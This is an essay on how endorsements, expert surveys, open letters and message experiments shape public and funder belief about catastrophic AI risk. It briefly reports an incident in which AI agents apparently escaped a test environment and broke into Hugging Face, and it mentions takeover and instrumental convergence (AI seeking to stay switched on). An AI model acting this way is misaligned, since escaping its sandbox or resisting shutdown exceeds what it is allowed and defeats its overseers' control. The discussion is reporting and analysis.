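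Peer review is better evidence because a competent person has looked for mistakes. But it covers only what the reviewers were asked to check, so a paper can be correct and still do little to support the warning its authors are known for. The clearest success among MIRI's five submissions in 2016 had already been published in the proceedings of a computer science conference, and an outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy's advisers still doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda was crucial to making AI safe.

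A donation shows that the donor believes in an organisation enough to fund it but, as Karnofsky found with Thiel, it may not be clear what the donor believes in. A foundation that publishes its reasons removes this ambiguity. Open Philanthropy explained in 2016 that its largest reservation was about the research itself. Someone who saw only the $500,000 grant might have concluded that Open Philanthropy was confident in the research.

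Transparency makes an organisation's errors easier to find, though it doesn't make the organisation right. An organisation that expects to survive inspection therefore has less reason to avoid it. Muehlhauser's frankness had already helped him with Karnofsky. MIRI later let Open Philanthropy publish the outside reviews of three MIRI papers. Before the reviews, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If that was true, their lukewarm opinions were weak evidence against MIRI. But the prediction also left outsiders with no obvious way to tell whether the research was any good.

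A donor can tell from an organisation's administration whether the money will reach the work. The theft of more than a fifth of MIRI's budget was a good reason to hesitate before giving, but it wasn't evidence that advanced AI would be safe. Karnofsky listed MIRI's improved operations among the things that changed his mind, though he gave them much less weight than the reception of Bostrom's book.

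The best evidence would be a record of correct forecasts about similar events, but nobody has one. The nearest substitute is a record of noticing problems before other people did. MIRI's early description of the alignment problem is some evidence of this kind, and Open Philanthropy's advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for that reason. The early description is more relevant than the speech recognition software that Karnofsky had suggested, although an outsider could have assessed software more easily.

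An organisation's manner can cancel some of these advantages. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. The 2010 dispute over Yudkowsky's public statements concerned the same danger, but Open Philanthropy had spent months talking to researchers and was funding MIRI despite its criticism.

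### A celebrity's fame and a specialist's competence

A famous supporter gets people to listen, and some audiences judge the message by its supporter alone. When people cannot or will not study an argument, they fall back on rules of thumb such as trusting experts or agreeing with people they like, according to *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*. More attentive readers are affected too, because their opinion of the source can bias how they read the arguments. Endorsers may therefore matter even to a specialist who intends to judge a paper on its merits.

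A source's popularity can affect its persuasiveness more than its competence does. *Neurocognitive mechanisms of source credibility* reports an experiment in which doctors labelled medical claims true or false, and patients' ratings of a doctor affected persuasiveness more than the doctor's years of experience did. Simmonds and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Sundar in which a doctor's tweets about weight loss were more persuasive than an ordinary user's if the doctor had many followers, but less persuasive if the doctor had few. The finding is tentative because the experiment had only 63 participants, but it suggests that expertise can make a source less persuasive when other signs of credibility do not match it. An eminent computer scientist whose warning appears on an amateurish website may have the same problem.

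An endorser's fame is poor evidence that a claim is sound. Suppose a celebrity who likes bold ideas endorses 30 per cent of sound claims and 25 per cent of unsound ones. By the calculation above, the celebrity's endorsement raises the probability that a claim is sound from 5 per cent to only 6 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the specialist's. The celebrity may still be the better choice for a campaign that needs the public's attention, as long as nobody presents the endorsement as a technical judgment.

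### Endorsers with something to gain or lose

The people with the strongest record in AI tend to be those who build it, so the endorsers Karnofsky would have found most impressive also have the largest financial stake. People who notice an attempt to persuade them may feel manipulated and resist, and *Who do we follow online?* gives the example of health influencers who seem to be promoting products for commercial gain. A chief executive who warns that the company's own product could be catastrophic also arouses suspicion, though the motive is harder to judge. The warning looks sincere because it might frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also signals to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

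Dario Amodei, who had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique and now runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests, often by hindering new competitors.

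Parts of the plan fit that description better than others. Anthropic can afford risk assessments and outside testing more easily than a small company could, so requiring them of every company might protect it. The waiting period and the power to block training would mainly restrict companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and could let slower rivals catch up. A company that sells AI would likely oppose a general pause, but so would someone who honestly thinks a pause would fail. The plan alone is not enough to establish Amodei's motives.

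The support of three competitors adds less than it seems to. The agreement of Altman, Hassabis and Musk is notable because they have reasons to resist anything that helps Anthropic. But they and Anthropic's head all run companies that could benefit from rules written around the current leading companies, so they do not count as four independent experts in the endorsement calculation.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Rotblat's from the Manhattan Project are strong evidence of sincerity. Tallinn's donations are similar evidence, and he later co-founded two more organisations, including the Future of Life Institute. But sincere people can be mistaken, and those who resign are the most worried members of staff. Their colleagues who stayed had seen much of the same evidence, but staying doesn't show that each of them was unpersuaded, because they had salaries to protect and many may have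 shared the worry.

An interest is therefore a reason to seek confirmation from people who do not share it, such as academics without company funding or engineers who have left the industry. If Sacks is right about who would profit from Amodei's plan, legislators could exempt small companies or write stricter rules for large ones, but they would still have to find out from someone else how dangerous the technology is.

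## Whether experts agree, and whether their agreement moves the public

A legislator who distrusts the AI companies can ask AI researchers in general how dangerous the technology is. The experts-first strategy then works only if the researchers agree on an answer and other people change their minds when they hear it.

### What AI researchers believe

In an early study of expert opinion, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, respondents saw about a one in three chance that machines as capable as people would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Two of the groups had attended conferences on general AI or the theory of AI, so many of their members were already interested in the question.

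The research group AI Impacts has since run four surveys of researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. The last column of the table gives respondents' median probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2016 the question was about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

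| Survey | Responses analysed | Response rate | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts did not publish the newest results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the mean estimate was 18 per cent. About half the researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and about a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

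The researchers' estimates varied widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, pointed out that a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concluded that the field cannot agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to trust. One reader replied that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same policy, which is to make the chance far smaller.

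The reply is right about the size of the risk. About three-quarters of the researchers put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 10,000 times Lewis's one-in-a-million limit for taking a small probability seriously. But they do not agree on what to do about it. Asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Far more of them, 72 per cent, wanted to expand safety research. A campaigner can therefore truthfully say that most of these researchers consider the danger worth studying, but not that most of them want a pause.

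Other risks also worry them more than extinction. In the same survey, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. A person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about something already happening.

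The agreement looks stronger in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey for which Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, mostly from academics. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can think that researchers should look into a danger without expecting it to happen.

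Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 per cent, which is inconsistent with the detailed results, where 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most respondents knew almost nothing about one of the main arguments that AI is dangerous.

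The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests explaining the concepts first. This may be good advice, but the survey cannot show that it would work, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme Field belonged to.

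Two smaller surveys date from autumn 2026, when the subject was constantly in the news. In one of them, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, puts the share who wanted to slow or stop development at more than half. Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

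The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak. Some respondents said that nobody knows enough to give a figure. A median leaves them out, although their answer may be the most defensible.

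### Who replies, and to what question

Nine out of ten researchers invited to the newest AI Impacts survey did not take part. About 760 of the almost 20,000 people invited gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The results represent those who didn't reply only if they think like those who did. If worried researchers were keener to answer, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar criticism of the 2023 survey.

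Katja Grace, who leads the series, defended the 2023 survey in *FAQ* (2025). Grace reports that the invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and that about 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and had no cause to promote.

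That makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result. People who found the questions silly may still have stayed away, and a tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of nonrespondents had declined because of their opinions. Grace thinks the true share is smaller. At least one known bias lowered the estimates, since researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often and gave higher probabilities. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts uses to find people.

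Experts' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent for both the general version and one limited to the next 100 years, but 10 per cent for one that specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. These medians are inconsistent, because an outcome with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a chance of at least 10 per cent.

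Forecasts of when AI will match people vary even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. A machine that can do every task could do every job, so these dates should be close together. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, a group of respondents gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower when the question was asked differently. Grace points out that nobody is known to have found such a large effect again.

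The survey figures are therefore rough indications of concern. Grace agrees, and thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Campaigners sometimes use them less carefully. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI told viewers that the median AI researcher sees roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and respondents were not told to assume that development would continue unchecked.

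Experts gave lower estimates when asked a more precise question. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Some of the disagreement about the danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

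### Where the public is more worried than the experts

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts the same questions. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. More of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, at 64 per cent against 39 per cent of the experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found less optimism in both groups but a similar gap, with 33 per cent of practitioners and 10 per cent of the public viewing AI's long-term effects favourably. False information was one of the most pressing worries for both groups in both studies.

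The public appears to be more worried about extinction than experts are, although nobody seems to have asked both groups the same question. A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would lead to human extinction, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. This figure alone does not show a gap, because a researcher who estimates the risk at 10 per cent might well call it moderate too. A YouGov poll for Yahoo News in October 2025 is clearer because it asked how likely the outcome was, and few people would call a 10 per cent chance likely. It found that 53 per cent of the adults polled thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

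The order reverses for a smaller and more concrete disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public only 35 per cent. The public also expected less technical progress than the experts did in 71 per cent of the panel's forecasts. Many people therefore seem to believe readily that AI will destroy the world but doubt that it will soon cause a large accident. Anyone who takes the forecast of a smaller disaster seriously might do more good by telling the public about it.

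The public may also be more willing than researchers to slow AI down. The headline finding of a September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2024 were evenly split over its pace. Nearly two years separate the surveys, so events in between may explain part of the difference.

### What experts have signed

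Most people never see a survey of researchers. They are more likely to hear about a public statement signed by famous people. Such a statement shows that its signatories agree, but not how many of their colleagues agree with them.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI research priorities. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind. The letter endorsed research to make AI robust and beneficial, and did not mention extinction. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month.

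The one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. AI Impacts surveyed researchers about five months later, and their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because AI Impacts invited researchers from more venues the second time, but it gives no sign that the leaders of the field had changed their colleagues' minds.

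The October 2025 statement went much further, calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the three companies did not. Other signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The celebrities helped show that the demand had support across political divisions.

Company staff made another, milder request in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) began with more than 1,100 signatures from employees of leading AI companies and later had 1,386. The signatories, who included OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would make a slowdown possible, but the signatories did not request one. One signatory added that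 a badly implemented version could make things worse.

In October 2026 Hinton published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, all writing in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and asked governments to put auditors inside the companies. They considered such an explosion uncertain, because limited hardware or diminishing returns could prevent it. But Horvitz had belonged to the 2009 panel whose scepticism Hanson cited against Yudkowsky, so the paper is a good example of expert opinion moving towards an unusual claim.

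Individual researchers went further that autumn. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

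At an event in Toronto in November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. It describes fears on that timescale as unusual even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. It also calls the people in this field "a small world", so their warnings are not independent of one another.

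No study appears to have measured how any of these statements affected public opinion. The YouGov poll came before the 2026 warnings and the Politico poll during them, but the polls used different questions, so the higher figure in the Politico poll is not evidence that opinion changed.

### From expert agreement to public belief

Psychologists have studied the effect of expert agreement most closely in the case of climate change. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that it works in stages. A person reads a consensus message, a statement of what share of experts agree, such as "97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that people are causing climate change", and raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. They then become more convinced that climate change is real, caused by people and worrying,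 which in turn makes them more willing to support action.

Later experiments support the early stages much better than the last stage. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading one message about the consensus raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, so the average reader gave a higher estimate than about 71 per cent of people who had not read it. Belief in the facts rose by only 0.12 standard deviations, so the average reader believed them more strongly than about 55 per cent of non-readers. The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few vaccination experiments to judge separately.

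*A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) extended the research beyond the United States, with more than 10,000 participants. It also tested whether the effects of communicating the consensus extended to support for action, and found no direct effect there.

| Outcome | 43 experiments on three topics | 27 countries, climate change only |
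|---|---|---|
| Perceived expert agreement | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the facts | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | not estimated | 0.05, possibly zero |
| Support for public action | not estimated | no direct effect |

Supporters of the theory reply that the effect on support for policy is indirect, through belief and worry. Dan Kahan disputed this in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), a reanalysis of the 2015 data. He argued that people who had read the message were not meaningfully more supportive of action than people who had not, and that the model's last step, from belief and worry to support for policy, rested on correlations between attitudes. *Influencing Climate Change Attitudes in the United States* (Rode and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 American experiments on many kinds of climate message. It found that support for policy was harder to change than belief, which is compatible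 with Kahan's argument.

In one experiment, telling people how many doctors trusted COVID-19 vaccines changed their behaviour. Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Doctors' Consensus Persistently Increases COVID-19 Vaccinations*, surveyed Czech doctors and found that about 90 per cent trusted the vaccines. Most of the public thought that only half of doctors did. The researchers told a randomly chosen group the real figure and followed about 2,100 people for nine months. Vaccination was around 4 percentage points higher in the informed group, and the difference lasted.

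The Czech message had advantages that a message about AI would lack. It corrected a large mistake, reported nearly unanimous agreement, and concerned something people could do alone and for free. A campaigner could report that 72 per cent of AI researchers want more safety research, which might surprise people who assume the field is complacent. But that is far below 90 per cent, and readers cannot do the research themselves.

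Opponents can also point to the experts who disagree. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports an American survey experiment in which even a modest amount of scientific dissent made people less willing to support an environmental policy. Dissent about AI is easy to find. In TVW's account of the debate, Scher's 10 per cent appears alongside LeCun's opinion that a few companies controlling everybody's information is a bigger danger than an AI takeover.

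### Following politicians instead

People may pay more attention to political leaders than to scientists. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), American students judged either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. Without any party label, they judged it by its contents. Once they learned which party supported it, they followed their own party even when the proposal contradicted their usual views, and most believed they had judged it on its merits.

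Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tracked American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*. Politicians' statements and votes strongly influenced concern, as did the state of the economy, while the spread of scientific information had very little effect. However, Merkley and Stecula (2021) found in *Party Cues in the News* that Republican voters became more sceptical after the news carried more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians.

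John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) offers some evidence that voters do not follow their party blindly. People in his experiments who received a reasonable amount of information about a policy responded to the policy itself at least as much as to their party's position. Voters rarely have that much information outside an experiment, especially about a technical subject.

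The Politico poll found little difference between Republicans and Democrats over extinction from AI, so voters do not yet seem to see it as a partisan issue. That could change quickly if leaders took opposing positions. President Trump has stressed the importance of beating China in AI and has tried to limit regulation by the states, while Sanders, one of the best-known politicians on the left, sponsors the bill to ban superintelligence. The climate research suggests that Sanders's support could put some Republicans off, so it is worth seeking supporters in both parties before either adopts the cause. A scientist whom both parties trust may do more by briefing their politicians than by addressing their voters.

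### Tests on AI itself

Few experiments directly test whether expert endorsement changes what people think about AI risk. Field randomly assigned the experts in the 2025 survey to read one of several passages, including one by Stuart Russell. But the passages made different arguments, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of Russell's reputation from the effect of his argument. A proper test would show people the same claim with and without the experts' names, or tell a random group what AI researchers believe, and then ask participants about their policy views as well as their beliefs.

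Consensus messages on climate change increase concern because most people underestimate how far scientists agree. A test of such messages on AI might disappoint campaigners, because many people already think the danger is greater than the typical researcher does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed an audience at Harvard before they heard Soares speak. Their median estimate of the risk was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023, so an accurate report of expert opinion might have reassured them.

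## What experiments show about warning the public of catastrophe

Campaigners can cite expert opinion, but they can also describe the danger itself, and researchers have tested many messages that do this. The results depend heavily on whether the researchers measured people's beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, their concern about it, the policies they support, or their actions. A message that changes one of these may not change the others. For example, it may frighten people without leading them to act.

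### Small chances of great harm

People often treat a very small probability as zero. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told one group of American students that about one car trip in 3.5 million kills the traveller and one in 100,000 causes a disabling injury. They told another group that over 50 years of driving, the same risks add up to a 1 per cent chance of death and a 33 per cent chance of a disabling injury. Fewer than 10 per cent of the first group expected to wear a seat belt more often as a result, compared with 39 per cent of the second. Support for compulsory seat belts or air bags was 54 per cent in the first group and 78 per cent in the second. Even students who saw no reason to change their own habits often supported a law.

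People can react to the horror of an outcome and largely ignore its probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students to imagine paying to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For the shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10, although the shock was 99 times as likely.

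Someone who hears that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 may dismiss it, while someone who pictures the disaster may be almost as frightened by a 1 per cent chance as by a 50 per cent one. Neither reaction follows the expected harm calculation that usually justifies listening to unusual warnings. Vivid descriptions can therefore help a campaign, but they would help just as much if its warning were false.

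### Changing what people believe

The Harvard event in March 2026 is the most detailed study of how a talk changes beliefs about AI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people anonymously chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

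In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which they report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, using the middle of each range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one after the event and 6 a lower one.

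The change depended on how much people already knew about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

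This pattern fits Ruthenis's claim that persuasion works best the first time. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to follow the counterarguments. But only two experts changed their views, so the group's apparent shift towards scepticism could easily be due to chance.

The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. Even so, the event probably did change people's answers, since they would otherwise be unlikely to shift so consistently in one direction within about an hour. The study cannot show whether the cause was Soares's arguments, the mood in the room or a wish to give the expected answer. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if the least impressed were the most likely to leave early, the results exaggerate the effect.

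The audience chose to attend, so the result is good evidence that such a talk can shift the views of interested newcomers, but weak evidence of how it would affect people who would never have come.

Written arguments seem to have less effect on people who have not sought them out. Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts showed about 500 people an argument that AI is risky. When they left out the counterarguments, estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3 per cent, according to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. The answer format (a text box, a slider or buttons) affected both people's first estimates and how much they changed them. Small differences between surveys that use different formats may therefore be due to the formats alone.

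The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested real news articles and videos on American and Dutch participants. *Paper summary* describes the aim as measuring awareness that AI might contribute to human extinction, an outcome closest to belief. These items are more realistic than messages written for an experiment, but a video and an article differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why one of them worked.

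### Raising concern

Concern seems easier to raise than belief. In a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the problem's scale. All the stories increased concern, according to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*.

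Describing an identifiable victim helped because it made the story more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, even though it was set in the future and the others came from news reports. So campaigners can make a harm vivid before it has happened. But this may not apply to extinction, which would have billions of victims rather than one whom readers could picture.

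Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Neuroscience News reports that they preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

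This is strong evidence that an individual can worry about both, but not that a newspaper or a parliament can attend to both with limited space and time. Segerie's experience with child safety suggests that one public concern can take up most of an adviser's day.

### Support for rules without fear of extinction

People may not need to believe in an AI catastrophe to support rules that would help prevent one. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives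 preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

Engagious also tried to make the catastrophic risks believable. Its first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Before the second round, details became public of a real incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Once the script described the incident instead of quoting the executives, people stopped dismissing the later dangers as scaremongering.

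The comparison between the rounds was not a controlled experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious gives no sample size either. But the result is plausible, since a real event counters the objection that nothing like this has ever happened. The result suggests that a campaigner struggling to find a more famous endorser might do better to explain an incident.

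Other messages can also raise support for regulation. In an experiment on AI's use of energy, Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made very little difference. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people read a three-minute article about the danger of AI. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned, and 56 per cent said they were more supportive of regulation. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, so Wilson's figures are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that read something else.

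Expressing support in a survey also requires little of people, so it does not show that they would change their vote over the issue, or accept higher prices or slower medical progress in return.

### Which warnings lead people to act

To create political pressure, campaigners need people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages Americans thought most likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, they gave 1,063 people 15 questions each. For each question, people picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

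Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether the weakest one would persuade anybody by itself. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Participants only chose between messages and did not have to do anything afterwards.

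Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result: people push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage less with dangers unrelated to their own lives. The first is the most doubtful, because *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death in 21 laboratories and could not reproduce its effect. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 127 articles, found that frightening messages generally do change attitudes, intentions and behaviour (d = 0.29), and that they work better when they also tell people what they can do about the danger.

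The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, is also hard to reconcile with the first explanation, because Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count it as a successful warning. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If so, the main obstacle to warning people about AI is that the danger is unfamiliar rather than deadly. Campaigners can address unfamiliarity, as Engagious did by describing the break-in at Hugging Face.

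Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a more direct test of action in March 2026. It had told potential funders in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that it wanted to measure both intentions and real steps, such as signing a petition. The preregistered trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, eleven in all, and measured their willingness to act.

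*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores. Environmental harm scored 100, the highest on the index, while job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index probably measures each harm relative to the strongest, so 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act, or that reading about extinction put people off.

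By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence of action than a stated intention, although it takes only a few seconds. Because the total includes readers of every message, it does not show how many people signed because of the warning about extinction.

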